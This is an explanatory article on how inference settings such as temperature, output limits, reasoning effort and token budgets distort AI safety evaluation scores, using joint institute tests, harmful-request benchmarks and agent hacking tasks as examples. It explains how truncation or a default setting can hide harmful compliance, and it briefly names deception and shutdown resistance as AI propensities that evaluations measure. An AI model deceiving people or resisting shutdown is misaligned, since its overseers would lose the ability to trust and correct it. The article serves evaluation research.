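# How inference settings distort the results of AI safety evaluations

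## What a safety evaluation measures, and the settings that can change it

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could do harm, or tends to. The models here are large language models, which are programs that read text and continue it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers give a model a set of questions or tasks and score its replies. The scores inform decisions about whether to release the model, what safeguards it needs and how it compares with others.

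Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Whoever runs the model must still choose how long a reply may be, how much randomness goes into choosing each word, which instructions come first, and whose computers to use. These choices make up the inference configuration, and every score depends on both the model and the configuration. In 2024, three government institutes gave one model the same arithmetic test and at first got scores more than five percentage points apart, partly because they set different length limits (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A configuration artifact is a difference that comes from the configuration but that people mistake for a fact about the model.

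### From the question to the score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help with dangerous laboratory work. One test item describes a failed procedure and offers four explanations, A to D, of which C is correct.

The harness is the software that sends each item to the model, collects the reply and scores it. Inspect, a harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has more than thirty settings for text generation alone, and UK AISI's *Options* lists and explains them. Before sending an item, the harness puts it into a prompt template, the fixed wording around the question, which may ask for step-by-step reasoning or a last line in a set format. There is no standard wording. The research group Epoch AI compared how four public code libraries run the same science benchmark and found four different templates, with default temperatures (a setting explained below)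 of 0, 0.5 and 1.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the developer, the provider or the evaluator places before a conversation. It may be a single line or several pages, and some harnesses send none. Even very short instructions can matter a great deal. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models* describes a one-word command in the system prompt that switches reasoning on or off in one of the company's own models.

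Next, the request must reach a machine that runs the model. A provider is a company that runs a model on its own machines and sells access through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. If a model's weights are public, many providers may offer it. A router is a service that passes each request to one of them. The best-known router is OpenRouter. Its *Provider Routing* explains that, by default, it picks a provider at random for each request, with odds that depend on price, speed and reliability. Consecutive test items may therefore go to different companies. Unless the evaluator asks for only providers that support every setting in the request, the router may pick one that ignores some of them, so the evaluator's log may show settings that never took effect.

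Some providers also quantize the model, which means storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and cost. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the rounding is coarse and can change the model's behaviour, although good methods limit the damage. The provider's serving software also groups requests from many users into batches and wraps each conversation in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the speakers' turns. With the wrong template, the model receives text in a format it never saw in training. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the same network of institutes under its new name, lists bad templates, quantization and software bugs among the causes of "degraded" serving, and warns that total scores alone may not reveal it.

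Only now does the model produce text. For every possible next token it computes a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, then the token's probability is

p(token) = exp(z / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens.

Take a borderline request that the model sometimes declines, and suppose that only three first words are possible: "Sorry" with a score of 2, "Sure" with 1 and "Here" with 0. At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Sorry" has a probability of 7.39 ÷ 11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give other odds from the same scores:

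| Temperature | "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so by convention the software takes the most probable token. If "Sorry" always leads to a refusal and the other two words never do, the same model refuses this request either every time or about half the time, depending on the temperature, which the evaluator may have left at its default.

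Top-k and top-p both remove the least likely tokens from the list. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens, while top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "Sorry" and "Sure" together reach 91%, so "Here" is dropped and the remaining probabilities become 73% and 27%. A seed, where the provider supports one, fixes the starting point of the random draws so that a run is easier to repeat. None of these settings guarantees identical replies, and NAAIMES notes that output varies even at temperature zero, for instance because of how providers batch requests. Evaluators also cannot always choose the settings. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning*, the API for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejects any temperature setting, so Inspect drops it and prints a warning.

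Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and providers often hide it from the user. The reasoning effort setting controls how much reasoning a model writes. Its levels have names such as "low" and "high", but the number of tokens each name stands for varies. For some older Claude models that do not accept these names, Inspect converts "high" to a budget of 16,000 tokens. For models that need a number, OpenRouter sets "high" to 80% of the output limit, which is 8,000 tokens when the limit is 10,000. If the evaluator does not set a level, GPT-6 Astra runs at medium effort and Claude Fable 5 at high.

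The output limit, often set by a parameter called max_tokens, is the maximum number of tokens a model can write in one response. When a response reaches the limit, the software cuts it off, which is called truncation. Hidden reasoning usually counts toward the limit. OpenAI warns developers that a response can reach the limit before the model has written any visible text, which produces an empty reply marked "incomplete". It suggests that developers starting out leave at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer. On the laboratory item, a model with a limit of 1,000 tokens might be cut off two sentences before answering C.

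The harness then converts the model's reply into a score. For a multiple-choice item, it searches the reply for a pattern, such as a last line that reads "Answer: C". If the model writes "the third explanation is correct" instead, or the reply ends before that line, the search finds nothing and the harness usually marks the item wrong. Free-text replies go to a grader, often a second language model with scoring instructions and its own temperature and output limit.

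An agent is a model that carries out a task by using tools over many turns. The scaffold is the software that lets the model do this by running the tools, keeping the memory and calling the model again after each step. The task budget is the total number of tokens or turns, or the total time or money, that the agent may use on one task. The output limit applies to each response separately, so an agent can stay within it every time and still run out of budget before finishing the task.

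### Capability, refusal and propensity

Safety evaluations produce three kinds of result, and the same setting can affect each of them differently.

A capability result concerns what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This account separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A test measures only performance, which a tight output limit or a broken chat template can lower without changing competence.

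The refusal rate is the share of requests a model declines. A high rate is good if the requests are harmful but a nuisance if they are harmless. A refusal can come from the model itself or from a separate filter that the provider runs around it. For Anthropic's API, Inspect has an option that sends a request blocked by such a filter to another model, so a reply under one model's name may come from a different one.

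*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) roughly defines propensities as what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Deception and resistance to shutdown are examples. The French AI safety centre CeSIA describes a system that can write malicious code but never does so unless someone asks. Its coding skill and this tendency need separate tests, because a test of one would not reveal the other.

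More capability does not lower a score on an ordinary test, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) points out that too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. An adviser with no aversion to risk is reckless, and one with a great deal of it is paralysed. The paper also criticises many propensity tests for mixing up the propensity with capability or refusals. For example, a model that tends to lie will look honest if it is too weak to keep its lies consistent.

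Voudouris (2026) compares both capabilities and propensities to fragility, which engineers measure by finding the force that breaks an object. On this view, evaluators should measure power-seeking by how the unsafe behaviour changes with incentives and cues, rather than by its average rate over a set of prompts. A setting that changes the result therefore doesn't always distort it. If a model deceives under one system prompt and not under another, that difference may be what the evaluator wanted to learn. The result becomes an artifact when someone reports the rate under one prompt as the model's general rate.

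### One fault, opposite errors

Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 capability questions correctly if it had room to finish, but the output limit cuts off 15 of those answers before the final letter, so it scores 65. The same model then receives 100 harmful requests under the same limit. With enough room, it would give usable help with 40 of them, but the limit cuts off 15 of those replies while they are still on background and general remarks. The grader, which looks for usable harmful content, therefore finds 25 cases. The limit makes the model look weaker in the first test, which someone may notice and complain about, and safer in the second, which is a more welcome result and so probably less likely to prompt a check. A person who wanted the harmful help would raise the limit and get all 40 replies.

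The direction of the error also depends on the scoring rule. Some harnesses detect refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that". If a model was about to refuse but used up its tokens on hidden reasoning, it returns an empty reply, and the harness finds no refusal phrase and records compliance. The model then looks more dangerous than it is. If the harness instead counts empty replies as refusals, the model looks safer than it is on harmful requests and over-cautious on harmless ones.

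### Artifacts and true differences between systems

Some effects of inference settings are real differences between deployed systems, not artifacts. Suppose two companies sell access to the same open model. One runs it at 16-bit precision with a careful system prompt, and the other runs it at 4-bit precision with no system prompt. If the second company's version helps with more harmful requests, its customers do receive more harmful replies. The difference becomes an artifact if a newspaper reports that "the model" is unsafe, or if a researcher compares the second company's version with a rival model and attributes the gap to the rival's better training.

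The same number can be sound evidence for one claim and misleading for another. A practical check is to keep the weights fixed and change the setting. If the gap closes, the configuration produced it, and the next question is whether anyone encounters that configuration outside the test. For example, a 1,000-token limit that exists only in the evaluator's script doesn't match any product people use.

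Using the same settings for every model does not solve the problem either. A limit of 4,000 tokens is plenty for a model that answers in 300 tokens but cuts off one that reasons for 6,000. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to score all models by the same rules, but to decide how closely prompts and inference settings should match based on the purpose of the test.

### The most a model can do, and what it usually does

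An evaluation's purpose largely comes down to which of two questions it is meant to answer. The first is what the model could do at most, which matters to anyone worried about a determined attacker or about abilities that no one has yet brought out. Answering it calls for high reasoning effort, generous limits, good tools, prompts tuned to the model, several attempts per task and often safeguards switched off. Finding such conditions is called elicitation, which UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* connects with testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. The second question is what the model usually does. Answering it calls for an average over many replies, using the settings that ordinary users get, with the default effort, the product's own system prompt and safeguards on.

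The borderline request from the temperature table shows how much a model's typical behaviour can differ from its behaviour over repeated attempts. At temperature 1, the model complies about one time in three. The chance of ten refusals in a row is 0.665 to the tenth power, or about 1.7%, so a user who asks ten times has about a 98% chance of getting help at least once. An evaluator who asked ten times at temperature zero would probably have seen ten refusals and learned nothing about either probability.

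The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as requiring signatories to match their elicitation both to what potential misusers could manage and to the model's expected use. No single configuration does both, because a run at default settings reveals little about the worst case, and the rate of deception found under prompts tuned to produce it is a poor estimate of how often users will encounter it.

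## Answers cut off by an output limit: the 2024 joint test and the 2025 puzzle dispute

The arithmetic test on which three government institutes disagreed took place in October and November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model with public weights, as practice for joint work. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which they belong, knew that models had nearly solved the benchmarks, but used them anyway because it wanted to compare methods, not to learn something new about the model.

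### The joint test

The benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. All three teams put eight solved examples into the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. Singapore still measured 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and logs, went through the transcripts together, and found that their harnesses extracted the final answer differently and allowed different numbers of tokens for the reasoning. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

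Singapore's first run counted 10.1% of the answers as wrong, and the corrected run counted 3.8%, so more than 60% of the first run's errors came from the test rather than the model. The network does not report how many of these came from answer parsing and how many from token limits. The two causes are hard to separate because a reply that stops early may not contain an answer for the parser to find.

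The teams' other large disagreement, on SQuAD2.0, came from differences in their prompts, not a bug. SQuAD2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, so it shows whether a model makes things up. Its score, F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The UK team used basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The US team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time tuning detailed instructions, and got 82.7. The UK and US teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but these cover only chance variation under one prompt, and scores differed by up to 9.4 points between prompts. The US score is closer to the most the model can do, while the UK score is closer to what a user asking a plain question would see.

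Agents, which the network tested jointly in 2025, have many more settings. The output limit is the easiest to analyse because a short formula gives its effect.

### What truncation does to a score

Let t be the share of responses that reach the output limit, and s the score on the responses that finish. If every cut-off answer counts as wrong, then

measured score = (1 − t) × s.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 300 of its responses reach the limit and are marked wrong, and 560 of the other 700 are correct. It gets 80% of its finished answers right, but its measured score is 56%. With enough room, it would have scored between 56%, if it had got all 300 wrong, and 86%, if it had got them all right. Dropping the cut-off answers and reporting 80% would probably overstate its ability, because harder problems usually take longer and the 700 that finished are probably the easier ones. A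 second model that writes shorter answers, gets 70% of its finished answers right and reaches the limit only 5% of the time would measure 66.5%. It would look about ten points better than the first model, but nobody could tell from those two scores whether it was better.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran the cleanest demonstration. He gave one small open model, Qwen3-8B, the 1,319 GSM8K test problems again and again, at temperature zero and with the same scoring rule, and changed only the output limit:

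| Output limit (tokens) | Responses cut off | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

The row for 256 tokens breaks the simple formula. Only 40.8% of the responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct, so at least one response in ten reached the limit and still earned the mark. Presumably the right number was already in the text when the limit came. The general formula needs a third quantity, the score on cut-off answers, here called c:

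measured score = (1 − t) × s + t × c.

The size of c depends on the scorer. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, ran four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on tens of thousands of questions. They limited responses to 256 tokens on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 512 on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge. The limits cut off 65% of the MMLU responses and 57% of the MedQA responses. A program that looked for the chosen letter still found one in about 88% to 95% of the MMLU responses, so most of the cut-off ones must already have named an answer. By that count, the largest model got 82.1% right. A second language model graded the same responses for correctness and completeness, and gave full marks to only 58.3%. Garg and Sagtani attribute part of this gap to the grader's stylistic preferences and part to truncation, but they don't separate the two. They recommend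 limits that fewer than 5% of responses reach.

Models used as graders can also run out of tokens. In *Retrieved but not ranked* (2026), a study of search methods, the judge model reached its output limit in 63.3% of 2,000 responses. The harness still extracted a verdict from the cut-off responses and raised no error. The study discarded the whole condition because "a parsed response is not a concluded one".

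A tight output limit does more harm when a model reasons, because the reasoning uses tokens that the answer needs. When Verma switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and kept the 256-token limit, the reasoning used all 256 tokens in every response and the score was 8.4%, against 51.55% without reasoning. Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, found the same effect in larger models. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then allowed it only a fraction of that number. At half its usual number, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 17% of competition mathematics problems when it reasoned and 53% when it had to answer directly. Grok 4.1 was much less affected and still solved 83% with reasoning at a tenth of its usual number. Su and colleagues suggest that unfinished reasoning misleads the models. A simpler explanation, that the models ran out of tokens before giving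 an answer, would produce the same scores.

### When it changes the conclusion

An output limit distorts a comparison most when one side writes longer answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) compares small mathematics models with further-trained versions of them. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the original model ran out on 30.6% of its responses and the further-trained ProRL on only 2.0%. Doubling the limit halved the original's rate to 15.5% and reduced ProRL's estimated advantage from 3.27 to 2.56 in log-odds, which is a fall in the odds ratio from about 26 to about 13. On this measure, about half of the apparent gain from training came from the original model running out of tokens, which it still did fairly often at the higher limit.

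Training can also lengthen a model's answers until they exceed the output limit. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. The student learned to work through cases in prose, as its teacher did, and at one checkpoint 65.3% of its answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. If cut-off answers count as wrong, the student could score at most 34.7% at that checkpoint, even if every finished answer was correct. Accuracy on finished answers had risen from 65.6% to 84.5%, though these may have been the easier problems. Under this scoring, the training method ranked as the most destructive in the study. One of the problems counted as "lost" asked for four integers given the sums of their pairs, and the student's answer stops mid-expression.

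Larger limits have reduced truncation but not eliminated it. *GVS5H* (2026), a paper about coding, allowed Qwen3.8-27B 128,000 tokens, and 150 of its 500 runs reached that limit. With 250,000 tokens, 124 runs still reached the limit, and the score rose only from 66.8% to 70.0%. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 never reached 128,000. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, raising the limit repeatedly cut truncation from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, which suggested that truncation depended at least as much on the difficulty of the problems as on the limit. Some models keep writing when they are stuck, so a higher limit mostly makes those failed runs longer. Some providers also impose a lower limit than they advertise, so an evaluator may not get the higher one.

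Truncation can also be common without changing a study's conclusions. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorts problems by how often a model solves them. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens cut truncation from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two runs at the same limit. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a way of auditing benchmark scores, found that truncation had lowered two models' GSM8K scores, but a rerun without truncation did not change the audit's conclusion. This makes sense because the audit looks at the gap between scores on two sets of questions, and a limit that lowers both scores about equally leaves the gap mostly unchanged. Readers often cannot check whether truncation affected a result. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) repeats an earlier study that had used a 512-token limit and reported no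 truncation rate. In the new study's harness, that limit cut off 45% of the answers on one mathematics benchmark. The effect under study persisted when the researchers raised the limit, but readers could not have known that from the original paper.

### The puzzle dispute

In June 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set off a public argument, much of it about output limits. The paper tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. In River Crossing, N pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The models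 had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. The Claude and DeepSeek models could output up to 64,000 tokens, and each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had usually used only a small part of the tokens available to them. Writing the solution procedure into the prompt for Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities and might face a fundamental barrier.

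Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and blamed the design of the test. Long solutions might not fit within the output limit, some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the automatic scoring could not distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that could solve it but did not write out thousands of moves.

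The argument about length turned on how many tokens a solution needs. The first version of the reply assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at each step of its reasoning. The total then grows with the square of the number of moves, and 64,000 tokens run out at six or seven disks, close to where the models had failed. Readers pointed out that the models in fact wrote the list only once. Lawsen corrected the calculation, using about 10 tokens per move:

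| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | no |

Most of the models had collapsed before nine disks, where the list of moves takes about 5,000 tokens. The corrected reply acknowledges this and argues instead that the models stopped early without being cut off by the limit. Its evidence is a transcript from a third-party replication, in which a model breaks off a solution "to avoid making this too long". If that was common, the failures were real but reflected a tendency to stop early rather than a lack of ability, and a higher limit would not have prevented them.

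The objection about River Crossing is correct. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and Shojaee and colleagues still scored the models as failing it. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so the impossible puzzles added failures at larger sizes but cannot explain where the failures began.

To avoid the length problem, Lawsen asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, using under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of 32,767 moves would have needed some 330,000. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for a firm statistical result. Lawsen also reports testing the same models as Apple, but of the four named in the reply (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5), only Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears in Apple's experiments. The task differs from Apple's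 too. Writing a program for Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, and a model can know the program well without being able to carry out a thousand moves in order. Apple found that giving models the written procedure did not help, which suggests that they knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it.

Small errors may account for part of the collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability p and never corrects its mistakes, the chance of a perfect list of T tokens is p to the power T. With p at 99.99%, that chance is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. Each extra disk doubles T and so squares the chance of success, so accuracy can seem to collapse suddenly even though the model is no worse at any single step. Lawsen mentions this formula but objects that it ignores a model's ability to notice its limits and adapt. The formula also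 does not fit all of Apple's data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve disks but after move 100 with ten, whereas with a constant error rate the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

Based on the two papers, the output limit would have started cutting off answers at 13 disks and does not explain the collapse that Apple reported. The unsolvable puzzles were a plain scoring error. The remaining finding is that reasoning models of early 2025 did not produce long, exact lists of moves, whether because they couldn't or because they gave up. Those models are now well over a year old, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are no guide to current systems.

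### Output length and harmful replies

Tests of harmful behaviour were sensitive to output length well before reasoning models appeared. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a standard test for attacks that try to get harmful content out of a model. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens the model was allowed to write could change this rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had not standardised this limit, so the team considered their results effectively impossible to compare.

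Suppose a model begins a reply with "Here is a scene in which a chemist explains the process to a student," and says two paragraphs later that it can't give the actual steps. With a limit of 20 tokens, the reply is cut off before the refusal phrase, and the harness records a successful attack. With a limit of 200 tokens, the reply includes the phrase, and the harness records a refusal. In either case, the harness doesn't check whether the reply contains anything harmful.

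HarmBench fixed the length at 512 tokens, enough for the rate to settle, and replaced the phrase search with a trained classifier that judges the content. To qualify, a classifier had to handle difficult cases, such as a model refusing at first and then complying. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) found that there was still no common standard. Some researchers fixed how much the tested model wrote, and others fixed how much of the reply the judge read. The paper recommends letting the model finish and judging the full response, because that is what a user would receive. This advice has since become more pressing because a reasoning model can use up 512 tokens before it starts its answer.

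### Auditing for truncation

The first check is to count the responses that hit the output limit. This takes little work because most APIs return a stop reason with each response, which shows whether the model finished or was cut off. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) also estimate how much the truncation matters. For each model and type of test, they multiply the truncation rate by the difference in pass rate between cut-off and finished responses. They flag the result if the product is 0.04 or more in either direction.

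The general formula from above explains the product. Rearranged, it reads

measured score = s + t × (c − s),

so the product t × (c − s) is exactly the distance between the overall pass rate and the pass rate on finished responses. A product of −0.04 means that the cut-off responses pull the result down by four percentage points. Wang and colleagues chose 0.04 because a shift of that size disappears in the ordinary noise of their difficulty estimates. A test with less noise would need a stricter threshold.

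The audit covered tests of four things: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and standing firm when a user insists on a falsehood. With nine reference models, this gave 36 combinations of model and test, and the audit flagged one. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached the output limit on 22.9% of the harmful requests, and its cut-off replies passed 44 percentage points less often than its complete ones. Multiplying the share cut off by the difference in pass rate gives −0.10. The model reached the limit because hostile prompts sent it into endless loops of adding accent marks to letters, not because the limit was tight.

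Five further models, including two that reason at length, gave 20 combinations, of which the audit at first flagged eight. Wang and colleagues raised the limits for the two reasoning models, fixed a fault in one of the scorers and repeated some runs, after which three flags remained. In the test with the insistent user, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had reached the original limit in 95.7% of its replies, compared with 8.1% under the new limit of 24,287 tokens. It remained the worst case on detailed instructions, where 48.5% of its replies were still cut off and the measured pass rate was about 22 percentage points lower than the rate on finished replies.

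On harmful requests, cut-off replies passed less often than complete ones for all nine reference models, even though a reply that stops early has less room for harmful detail. This is probably because refusals take only a few sentences, so most replies that reach the limit come from a model that has complied and already written something harmful. The gap therefore mainly reflects which replies grow long, and it does not show that the limit made the models look more dangerous. Some of the cut-off replies that the judge passed might also have turned harmful if they had continued.

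For the same reason, the product is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Wang and colleagues describe it as an upper limit on the error from truncation, but it compares cut-off replies with finished ones rather than with what the cut-off replies would have become. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies to harmful requests reach the limit, and the judge passes 90% of the cut-off replies and 90% of the finished ones. Because the two rates are equal, the product is zero, and the model appears to be safe 90% of the time. If all 180 cut-off replies that passed would have become harmful, the true figure is 72%.

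Rerunning the affected items with a higher output limit avoids this guesswork and need not take much compute. *Compile, Don't Memorize* (2026), which compares methods for working with long documents, estimated the length of every output in 16 result files and flagged the 176 that came within 2% of the limit. Most came from a competing method whose limit the researchers had mistakenly set too low. Without this check, the error would have made the paper's own method look better by comparison.

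## Token budgets for agents: the UK institute's cyber tests

In 2025 the network of institutes whose arithmetic results had differed held a joint test of agents. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office wanted to know how much the task budget and other settings affect results on hacking tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings.

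### The 2025 joint agent test

The teams tested two open models, labelled E and F, on capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must break into a deliberately flawed program or file and find a hidden string called the flag. They used 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 much harder ones from Cybench. Each model made ten attempts per task at temperature 0.7, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

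Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens gained almost nothing. The teams also worked out the results for smaller budgets without rerunning the models. For example, they counted an attempt as a success at 500,000 tokens only if the agent had succeeded using no more than 500,000 tokens in total. One long run therefore gives a result for every smaller budget, provided the agent doesn't pace itself according to the limit. Both models reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens.

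Model E nevertheless ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but the transcripts suggest that this high rate does not mean its budget was far too small. In 55% of its attempts, Model E repeated nearly the same reasoning from one turn to the next, and in 29% it made an identical tool call at least three times in a row. Model F tended to give up early, using a tool meant for that purpose, and hit the limit on only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts.

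A generous token budget can become tight when another setting changes. When the teams removed the tool for running Python scripts, the agents found workarounds, such as starting Python from the command line, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F.

On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score by about 39%, even though the model tried more than twice as many different actions. Model F's score barely changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that top-p and top-k explain the difference. Model F ran with a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64, which removed unlikely tokens at every temperature, while Model E ran without either restriction.

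The report is inconsistent about which model is the sensitive one. Its list of key findings names Model F, as does the summary on the UK institute's website, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The statistical analysis and the detailed results both point to Model E, so the list probably names the wrong model.

### What changed by March 2026

Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might make better use of a large budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, confirmed this. The institute worked with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each used some of its private hacking tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

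The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million, already four times the joint test's baseline, would have concluded that the models could not solve those tasks.

Older models also gained, but less. UK AISI could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. But the models differed even in the same type of scaffold, so the ability to use a long run seems to depend at least partly on the model. The samples were also too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so the exact shape of the curves could change with more data.

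### How a budget sweep works

A team from UK AISI then extended the method beyond hacking in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and added existing data from two of the institute's cyber tests. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its final score. The average score at each budget forms a capability curve. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

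These budgets count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent scaffold usually resends the whole history to the model every turn, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of history uses at least 100,000 tokens per turn. A budget of 2.5 million tokens allows at most 25 such turns.

Long runs are also limited by the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The smallest window among the six models was 200,000 tokens. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold had the model write a summary and replaced the earlier turns with it, a process called compaction. Without compaction, a run would stop when the window was full, even if budget remained, and the curve would flatten for a reason unrelated to the model's skill. However, a summary can omit a detail that the agent needs later.

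The agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the agent whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. A second model ended the run if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct. This is generous when the agent can't tell which of its answers is right. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, where resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with feedback and 9.3 without. The feedback is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but someone with an open research question gets no such feedback.

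### Equal gains from each doubling

In the March study, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If the success rate is p₀ at a budget of B₀, and b is the gain per doubling, then the rate at a larger budget B is

p(B) = p₀ + b × log₂(B / B₀).

UK AISI illustrates the stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million is a 25-fold increase, or log₂(25) ≈ 4.64 doublings. The gain is 25 points, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. The rule then fills in the other budgets:

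| Budget per attempt (tokens) | Success rate under the rule |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% |
| 5 million | 12.1% |
| 10 million | 17.5% |
| 20 million | 22.9% |
| 50 million | 30.0% |
| 100 million | 35.4% |

Raising the budget from 2 to 5 million tokens adds 7 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 50 to 100 million adds only 5. To reach 60%, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens per attempt. The rule fails below about 1 million tokens, where it gives a negative success rate, and the curve has to flatten before it reaches 100%. It describes the middle of the range, where most evaluators set their limits.

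An evaluator can also split the same tokens among several short attempts instead of using them all on one long one. Suppose each attempt of 2 million tokens has a 5% chance of solving a given task. Twenty-five of them use as many tokens as one attempt of 50 million, and if they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%, which is far better than 30%. But an average success rate of 5% could also mean that the model always solves five tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case repeating the short attempts gains nothing.

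McFadyen and colleagues tested this by splitting a fixed budget across ten attempts and counting a task as solved if any attempt solved it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average success rate rose from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse than with one long attempt. The FrontierMath comparison is rough because the sample had only twelve problems, but it fits the other results. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, which suggests that they had become better at using one long run.

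### How the budget changes a time horizon

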